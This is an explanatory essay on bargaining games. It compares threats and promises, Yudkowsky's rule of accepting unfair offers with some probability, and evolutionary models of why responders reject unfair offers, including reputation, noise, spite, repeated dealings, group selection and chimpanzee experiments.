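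| Who gains from it | Both players | Only the responder |
| When the last mover pays for it | Whenever the promise works | Only when the threat fails |

Mutual defection wastes money that both players could have had. An unfair offer of 1 out of 10 wastes nothing if the responder accepts it, while a rejection destroys the entire 10. Alexander says that players who reason like economists do badly in both games, but in the ultimatum game this is true only of the responder, because the proposer could hardly do better. It helps to separate, as Schelling did, the part of bargaining that finds gains for both sides from the part that settles who gets more, which is the subject of his essay.

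The two commitments also cost the last mover money at different times. A second player whose promise persuades the first to cooperate must then give up 2 to keep it. A responder who makes a threat loses money only when it fails and they have to reject an offer, so the threat costs little if most proposers believe it. Suppose that proposers offer 1 to responders who will accept anything. A responder known to insist on 5 earns more than that on average if more than a fifth of proposers give in, since 5 × 0.2 = 1.

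*The Ultimatum Game*, an essay about a version in which two players can talk before they divide $100, makes a similar comparison. It imagines hardliners, who insist on $99 for themselves, and compromisers, who will accept $1 if they have to. Two compromisers get $50 each, a hardliner paired with a compromiser gets $99 and leaves the other $1, and two hardliners get nothing. Three of the four pairings share out the full $100, and two hardliners have reason to back down, since either would rather have $1 than nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, by contrast, only mutual cooperation gives the largest total, and both players have reason to defect from it.

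The same essay points out that a responder who could make an unbreakable vow could demand more than half, for example by vowing to reject anything less than $99. A money-maximising proposer would then settle for $1. Commitment alone therefore explains how a responder could get more, but not why real responders care about equal splits and usually accept 40%. Explaining that also requires an account of what makes people angry.

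If both sides can make binding commitments, both may lose. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, each bound by an offer as soon as it is signed. If their letters cross, both are committed to incompatible demands and there is no sale. Similarly, two players dividing 10 will get nothing if each is committed to getting 9.

The contrast between the games is less sharp when people have to produce the money before they divide it. Suppose each player must first spend 3 to create the 10. A responder who expects to receive 1 would lose 2 by taking part, so they stay out. If the responder can count on 5, both players take part and each gains 2. Here the ability to reject an unfair split increases the total, much as a promise does in the prisoner's dilemma. The standard experiment lacks this effect because the players don't have to produce the money.

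### Cooperating before the other's move is known

A responder always knows the offer before deciding whether to pay. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses without knowing what the other has done, and this seems to affect their choice. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, compared how people played with and without this information.

| What players knew about the other's move | Cooperated |
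|---|---|
| The other had defected | 3% |
| The other had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing | 37% |

The last figure is odd because the other player must have either cooperated or defected, so if people chose the same way as when they knew which, the rate should lie between 3% and 16%. In at least 18% of cases, people must have cooperated without knowing the other player's choice, although they would have defected had they known it, whichever it was. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds that someone who would make the same choice whatever they found out should also make it without finding out.

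Shafir and Tversky conclude that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility in turn. Alexander suggests instead that players half-consciously treat their own choice as deciding what similar people will do, which stops making sense once they know the other player's move. The percentages fit both explanations. Players may also have become suspicious of the game when they were told a move they had expected to be secret.

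None of these explanations can account for rejections, because the responder already knows the offer. The result also fits poorly with Frank's theory. If loyalty or guilt made people cooperate, those feelings should be strongest when people know that the other person has trusted them, yet 84% of players defected in that situation.

Later experiments in which players openly moved in turn gave different results. In the experiment by Blanco and colleagues, 38% of participants cooperated after the first mover had, slightly more than the 34% who cooperated when moving first. Second players in Fehr and Fischbacher's exchange game repaid trust even more often. People may feel more obliged to repay trust when the rules make it plain that the first player is taking a risk. Shafir and Tversky's 16% therefore shouldn't be taken as a general measure of how often people repay trust, although most people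 didn't repay it even in Blanco's experiment.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

A responder can discourage unfair offers by threatening to reject them all, but then both players get nothing if the proposer makes an honest mistake or has a slightly different idea of what is fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher who also writes about decision theory, proposed a milder rule, in which the responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing, on average, by making it instead of a fair one.

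Suppose that the sum is 10 and the fair share is 5. If the responder accepts an offer of x with probability p, the proposer earns p × (10 − x) on average, which is less than a fair offer would earn as long as

p < 5 / (10 − x).

The limit is 5/6 for an offer of 4 and 5/9 for an offer of 1. The table shows what happens when p is very close to the limit.

| Offer | Probability of accepting, just under | Proposer's average income, just under | Responder's average income | Average amount lost |
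|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always accept | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5/6 (83%) | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 5/7 (71%) | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 5/8 (63%) | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 5/9 (56%) | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

A responder who always rejects these offers leaves both players with nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an offer of 4 still earns the responder 3.33 and the proposer nearly 5 on average, so the proposer has no reason to prefer it to an equal split. In practice the responder would want the proposer's average to be more clearly below 5. Accepting an offer of 4 only 80% of the time, for example, lowers the proposer's average to 4.8 and the responder's to 3.2.

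Under this rule, the chance of rejection rises from 17% for an offer of 4 to 44% for an offer of 1. These are the same as the break-even rates worked out earlier for a whole population of responders. A selfish proposer who meets strangers doesn't care whether each of them rejects an offer of 4 one time in six or whether one in six always rejects it. Laboratory responders reject most very low offers, which is more often than needed to make them unprofitable.

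A responder could also follow the rule without relying on chance. In Andreoni and colleagues' ten-coin variant, a responder offered 40% of each coin could divide only eight of them, leaving the proposer with 48% of the money, less than an equal split would have brought. Schelling had noticed a related advantage of breaking a threat into parts. A small penalty for a small offence is more believable than a drastic one because carrying it out hurts the person who made the threat much less.

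### When players disagree about what is fair

The rule grew out of an earlier proposal about the prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) considers two players who meet for four rounds and can read each other's strategies in advance. In each round, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Over four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

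Now suppose that one player will cooperate in only three rounds and insists that the other cooperate in all four. The demanding player would get 14 and the other 9. Accepting is better than the 8 from mutual defection, but Yudkowsky argues that a player known to accept such deals will be offered nothing else. Once cooperation is possible, the prisoner's dilemma thus raises the same problem as the ultimatum game, since the players have to divide the gains and one of them can make an offer that the other may want to reject.

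A player who refused every deal except 12 each would lose out if the other player sincerely believed that 11 and 13 was the fair result. Yudkowsky suggested accepting a worse deal as long as the other player also ends up with less than the fair amount. For example, if the result is 10 and 11, the player who asked for 13 gets 11, less than the 12 they could have had, so they gain nothing by asking for too much. Both players still do better than they would with mutual defection.

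One reader proposed a less wasteful solution, in which each player receives what the other considers that player's fair share. In this example they would receive 11 and 12. Another reader objected that the player asking for 13 would then get 12 whatever they claimed, and could lower the other's income at no cost to themselves, as a spiteful player would. Some loss, even a tiny one, seems necessary to discourage exaggerated claims.

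This loss can add up when both sides ask for even slightly too much. *Cooperative Oracles*, which turns the idea into a mathematical procedure, works through a dilemma in which full cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection is worth 0. Each player thinks it fair to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each also insists that any reduction in their own payoff slightly reduce the other's. The best result both will accept is for each to cooperate about 77% of the time and earn about 0.77, almost a quarter less than they would earn from full cooperation.

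Neither version of the rule determines what is fair, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that he is assuming a solution to that problem. Under the rule, a responder who sincerely thinks 9 out of 10 is their fair share should accept an equal split less than one time in five, because the proposer should get no more than 1 on average. The procedure limits the damage only when two people's ideas of fairness are close.

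The rule also doesn't remove the need for commitment. A responder offered 4 would earn 4 by accepting, and gives up 0.67 on average by leaving the decision to chance. Yudkowsky answers that a rational person should choose as if setting the policy that others have already predicted, not just the single act. On this view, a responder whom others can predict has no reason to reconsider at the last step. Most economists would reply that the offer has already been made, so rejecting it can no longer influence it.

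Even on Yudkowsky's view, the policy pays only if proposers can predict it and adapt to it. A responder who follows it earns 0.56 on average, instead of 1, from a proposer who offers 1 to everybody whatever they do. Proposers might also try to become known for never adapting, so that responders give way to them. Each side would then be waiting for the other to move first, as in Schelling's exchange of letters.

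Responders in laboratory experiments usually can't announce in advance which offers they will reject. The proposer knows only how responders generally behave, so a single responder who becomes more willing to accept low offers will receive the same offers as before and earn more. Anonymous responders who care only about money therefore face a public goods problem, because they all benefit if proposers fear rejection, but each earns more by accepting low offers and free riding on those who reject them.

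## How rejecting unfair offers could evolve

Responders who free ride on other people's rejections also have an advantage in evolutionary game theory, where players follow fixed strategies instead of calculating. A strategy that earns more becomes more common, because successful players have more offspring or because others copy them. An evolutionary account of rejection has to explain how people who turned down money could do at least as well as people who took it.

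### Why simple selection favours accepting

In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) started with a game that allows only two offers, one high and one low. Suppose the sum is 10 and the offers are 4 and 1. Each pair plays twice, swapping roles, and the table shows what the player on the left earns in total.

| Strategy | Against selfish | Against lenient | Against fair | Against spiteful |
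|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** (offers 1, accepts 1) | 10 | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| **Lenient** (offers 4, accepts 1) | 7 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| **Fair** (offers 4, rejects 1) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| **Spiteful** (offers 1, rejects 1) | 9 | 13 | 4 | 0 |

Lenient players earn as much as fair ones unless somebody offers them 1, which they accept, earning 7 instead of 6. Selfish players have the same small advantage over spiteful ones. Whatever a player offers, rejecting never earns more than accepting.

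In a population of only fair and selfish players, the fair ones still increase as long as they make up more than 40%, because they earn 10 from each other while a selfish player gets only 4 from them. But when lenient players are also present, they earn the same as fair players while everyone offers 4, so the numbers of both drift at random. Each time a selfish newcomer appears, the lenient players gain slightly on the fair ones. Once fewer than a third of responders reject an offer of 1, making that offer earns the proposer more than 6 on average, and selfish players spread until nobody else is left.

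Nowak and colleagues got the same result in simulations where players could offer or demand any share. Both offers and minimum acceptable offers fell almost to zero.

Rejecting an offer can benefit a responder in a very small group, where making a rival poorer improves the responder's own position. Nowak and colleagues cite a calculation by Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler that responders should reject only offers below 1/N of the sum, where N is the size of the group. That threshold is a fifth of the sum in a group of five but only 1% in a group of 100, which is far below what real responders demand.

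### When word gets around

Nowak and colleagues then let proposers sometimes learn that a responder accepts low offers. Proposers who normally offer 4 offer these lenient responders slightly less on average. If the offer falls to 3, a lenient player who meets a fair one earns 9 in total and the fair player earns 11, instead of 10 each. Lenient players no longer drift into a fair population, and even a much smaller cut in the offer would keep them out.

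A population of selfish players is also still stable. But fair players now need to make up only 30% of the population to take over, so random disturbances will turn a selfish population into a fair one more easily than the reverse.

In the simulations where proposers could offer any share, 100 players each played about 50 games in each role per generation. A proposer offered the smaller of their usual amount and the lowest amount the responder was known to have accepted, and occasionally tried a little less. When nobody heard about past deals, offers stayed close to zero. As more players heard about each deal, offers rose to nearly half, and the minimum offers players would accept were slightly lower. Offers could rise without the same two players meeting again, as long as other players found out what a responder had accepted.

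The equal split also depends on the assumption that nobody demands more as a responder than they would keep as a proposer. Without that assumption, proposers who know every responder's minimum end up giving away almost the entire sum, because they must meet the minimum or get nothing. Reputation can therefore explain why responders hold out for more, but not why they settle for half.

Fehr and Fischbacher point out that people learn about reputations partly from what others say, which can be false. They also argue that reputation can't explain rejections in anonymous games unless people systematically overestimate what rejecting will earn them later.

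### Mistakes, experiments and luck

*Learning to be imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) models learning without reputation. It includes constant "noise", such as players making mistakes or trying something new, and assumes more noise among responders than among proposers. One reason for this assumption is that responders lose less from their mistakes, so they have much less reason to correct them. Suppose half of responders would reject an offer of 1, but only 2% of offers are that low. A responder who is willing to reject then loses 0.02 per game on average, while a proposer who offers 1 instead of 4 loses 1.5.

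Noise therefore keeps producing responders who reject unfair offers, and proposers do best to allow for them. Learning easily leads to outcomes that are Nash equilibria but not subgame perfect, as in the simulated division of $40 described earlier, where responders ended up with $10.

*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita, Nowak and colleagues, 2013) explains how fairness could evolve without assuming any difference between the two roles. In the simulations, 100 players all played one another, and then one player, chosen at random, copied somebody else's strategy. Players with higher earnings were more likely to be copied. Sometimes the chosen player adopted a random strategy instead, which is called a mutation. Selection is strong if earnings almost entirely determine whom people copy, and weak if earnings hardly matter.

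Under strong selection, offers and minimum demands again fell almost to zero. With weaker selection and suitable mutation rates, average offers were between 30% and 50% of the sum and average minimum demands were between 20% and 35%, similar to the results of experiments.

Rare mutations favour rejection because at most two strategies are then present at once, and the one that earns more when they meet has an advantage. In the table above, a fair player who meets a selfish one earns 6 and the selfish player earns 4. More generally, suppose one player offers and demands a share x, and another offers and demands less. The first player's offer succeeds and the second's fails, so the first earns 1 − x and the second earns x, a lead of 1 − 2x. Against a player who offers and demands a higher share y, the first player's lead is 2y − 1, which is negative if y is below a half. If the other player's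 share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average lead is

x(1 − 2x) + (x − x²) = 2x − 3x².

This is largest when x is a third. A higher demand beats more opponents, but by less.

Frequent mutations favour generous offers instead. If every strategy is equally common, an offer of p succeeds with probability p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is a half. Rejecting only loses money, so the best minimum is zero. Between these extremes, the most common strategy combines both tendencies. For a population of N players with a mutation rate u, and Nu above 1, Rand and colleagues calculate

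offer = (1 + Nu) / (4 + 2Nu), minimum = 1 / (2 + Nu).

With 100 players and a mutation rate of 2%, the most common strategy is to offer 37.5% and demand at least 25%.

These formulas hold only when selection is so weak that all strategies are almost equally common and the favoured one is only slightly more common than the rest. In the simulations, where selection was stronger, fair strategies had a clearer lead. But because Rand and colleagues looked for values of selection and mutation that reproduced human behaviour, and nobody knows the real values, the close match is weaker evidence than it seems. The simulated offers also varied more than real ones do.

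Rand and colleagues tested two predictions on 140 people who played the ultimatum game online for 40 cents. Those who found it harder to tell who was successful in daily life, a proxy for weak selection, offered and demanded more. Those who thought first impressions were unreliable, a proxy for frequent mutation, offered more but did not clearly demand more. Both results agree with the model, but single survey questions are very indirect measures of how a person's habits evolved.

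If people learn strategies instead of inheriting them, these models also depend on how people copy each other. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, cite an experiment in which imitation accounted for about 62% of strategic choices. They also describe evidence that people often copy others regardless of what it earns them, perhaps because earnings are harder to observe than actions. Selection would then be weak, as Rand and colleagues assume, but strategies might also spread for reasons their model leaves out.

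### Fairness as protection from spite

A spiteful player in the table offers 1 but rejects offers of 1. Two such players get nothing from each other, so spite normally dies out. But against a selfish player, a spiteful player earns 9 and the selfish player earns 1. Spite can therefore succeed if spiteful players mostly meet players unlike themselves.

The philosophers Patrick Forber and Rory Smead built on this idea in *The evolution of fairness through spite* (2014). Their key assumption is negative assortment, which means players meet others with different strategies more often than they would by chance. They found that this makes fairness more likely to evolve, but spite evolves too. Spiteful responders reject low offers, so a proposer who meets one does better by making a fair offer, earning 6 by offering 4 and nothing by offering 1.

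This would help explain why experimenters find both fair-minded and spiteful rejecters. However, the model requires people to tend to interact with others who behave differently from them, and people often live and work with others who behave as they do.

Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, found that spite can spread without negative assortment if some players are prejudiced, meaning they treat one another better than they treat everyone else. Suppose spiteful players normally offer 1 and demand 5. If two prejudiced, spiteful players each concede 2 to their own kind, they will offer 3 and accept 3, so they can make deals with each other while still rejecting outsiders' low offers. In the simulations, the share of spiteful players jumped once the concession was large enough for such deals. The model shows another way rejections could evolve, but it doesn't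 show that they lead to fairness, because spite came to dominate the population.

### Habits from repeated dealings

Rejecting unfair offers may never have been an advantage in one-shot games. The biologists Darine Zaatari and Trivers argue that people bring to the laboratory a sense of injustice that evolved when they nearly always met the same people again. Someone treated unfairly could retaliate or stop cooperating, and might get better treatment later. Because anonymous encounters with no future were very rare, Zaatari and Trivers think it would be surprising if people had evolved behaviour specifically for them.

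Being able to choose partners could produce similar habits. Suppose a responder who rejects an offer can find another partner, and is as likely to be the proposer as the responder next time. If people generally reach agreement, the average share from the next deal is 5 out of 10, whatever the usual split. If finding a new partner costs 1, the responder should reject anything below 4. Fehr and Fischbacher note that people could almost always leave unrelated partners during human evolution, and that partner choice strongly affects cooperation in experiments. Someone used to walking away from bad deals might also reject an offer of 2 in a laboratory, where there is no other partner.

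Repeating the game doesn't always lead to more fairness, though. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) models players who choose offers and demands at the same time in each round and react only to the other player's last move. In this model, longer games led to less fairness in the long run.

The reason is that some responders give in. Suppose the possible shares are 5 and 0.5 out of 10, and a responder demands 5 at first but then demands whatever the proposer last offered. A proposer who always offers 0.5 earns nothing in the first round and 9.5 in every later one. Offering 5 earns 5 each time. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the greedy proposer does better when

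9.5δ > 5, or δ > 0.53.

That is an average of just over two rounds. Responders who always demand 5 resist greedy proposers better, provided proposers adjust to their demands. Repeated dealings would therefore favour people who keep rejecting low offers over those who object once and then give way. The players in this model remember only one round, so people with longer memories might do better.

*Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) presents a related model in which the proposer owns a renewable resource, such as a fishery, and needs the responder's help to harvest it. An agreement uses up some of the resource, while a rejection lets it recover, so rejecting an offer postpones a harvest instead of destroying it. If the resource grows quickly, fairness is common and spite is rare. If it grows slowly, low offers and rejections dominate while the resource is depleted,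 and fair deals return when it is plentiful again. The responder can benefit from waiting only if the same pair keep dealing with each other, so the model supports the idea that rejection evolved for repeated encounters.

Zaatari and Trivers's own experiment offers only indirect support. They had 153 Jamaicans aged 13 to 20 divide the equivalent of $16. They predicted that men with more symmetrical bodies would offer less, because such men are healthier and stronger and need future cooperation less. Asymmetry accounted for about a quarter of the variation in young men's offers but was not linked to women's offers. Responders rejected only 15 offers, too few to test rejections well, and the researchers had to estimate many body measurements because participants had missed the second session.

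The main reply is that people can tell one-shot and repeated games apart. Fehr and Fischbacher report that most responders demanded more when they could build a reputation, and that people helped others in 74% of cases when they could gain a reputation and 37% when they couldn't. They also argue that human ancestors met some people often and others rarely, so evolution should have adjusted behaviour to the chance of meeting again.

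This rules out the idea that responders mistake a one-shot game for a repeated one, but they may still be following a habit that they adjust only partly. Responders demanded less when their reputation was not at stake, but still far more than self-interest would predict. A feeling that evolved because rejecting unfair offers was usually beneficial could produce this partial adjustment. This explanation is close to Frank's idea that anger commits people to retaliate, except that the feeling doesn't have to influence the current proposer.

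### Who pays for punishment?

In groups, punishers compete with people who contribute but leave the punishing to others, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. Suppose a group of 20 includes five free riders, and it costs 1 to punish each of them. Someone who punishes all five ends up with 5 less than a contributor who punishes nobody, although both benefit if the free riders reform. If members copy whoever earns more, punishment dies out, and free riders again earn more than contributors.

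Robert Boyd and colleagues proposed a solution in 2003 based on competition between groups. A contributor gives up the same amount however few free riders there are, but a punisher loses less as free riders become rarer. With one free rider in the group, a punisher ends up only 1 unit behind a contributor who doesn't punish, and with none the two do equally well. Groups with many punishers cooperate more and tend to win conflicts with other groups, and the losers then adopt the winners' customs. Even a small advantage in these conflicts can outweigh the small loss from punishing.

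Fehr and Fischbacher used a model of this type to simulate 64 groups, and added the option of punishing people who don't punish. Group size greatly affected the results.

| Whom members could punish | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Broke down in groups of 16 or more |
| Free riders | Still about 40% in groups of 32 |
| Free riders and people who failed to punish them | 70–80% in groups of several hundred |

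So cooperation in large groups depended on punishing people who didn't punish others. The Turkana of Kenya say they want to punish such people, but among the Ju/'hoansi, nobody punished those who stayed out of a dispute.

Migration weakens selection between groups by making them more alike. If newcomers replace 1% of each group each generation and nothing else changes, about 60% of an initial difference between groups remains after 50 generations. If they replace 10%, less than 1% remains. Fehr and Fischbacher consider this a serious objection to genetic group selection, since genetic differences between human groups are about as small as random mixing would produce. Cultural differences can survive more migration, because a free rider who joins a group of punishers will be worse off than the contributors there and so has reason to copy them.

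The evidence for cultural group selection is suggestive but incomplete. Fehr and Fischbacher cite cases in which victorious groups imposed their customs on others, and experiments in which people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when their group was in conflict with another. In 2003, they knew of no evidence that such conflict increased punishment. Models of cultural group selection also assume that punishers contribute, whereas in the Nottingham experiments free riders punished about as often as conditional cooperators.

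Competition between groups explains rejections in the ultimatum game less well. Rand and colleagues point out that a group whose members all offer and accept the minimum has the same total income as one whose members divide equally. Zaatari and Trivers add that each rejection makes the group poorer. Group selection could still favour rejections as a side effect of a general readiness to punish, but people's behaviour in different punishment games is only weakly correlated. Group selection could also favour rejections if people produced more when they expected a fair share, but in the standard game the sum to be divided is fixed.

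### Chimpanzees

If the tendency to reject unfair offers is very old, other apes might share it. Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello tested chimpanzees in 2007 with a mini-ultimatum game in which the proposer chose between two trays of raisins. Responders accepted almost any offer that gave them something, even when the proposer could have chosen an equal split.

In 2013 Darby Proctor and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Their chimpanzees chose between a token that brought equal rewards and one that favoured the chooser, and they chose the equal split more often when they needed their partner's cooperation to exchange the token. But the partners never rejected an unequal offer, so the result is evidence only about proposers.

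Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys sometimes stop taking part in a task when another animal gets a better reward for the same task. Their refusal doesn't reduce the other animal's reward, so it is more like rejecting an offer in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game.
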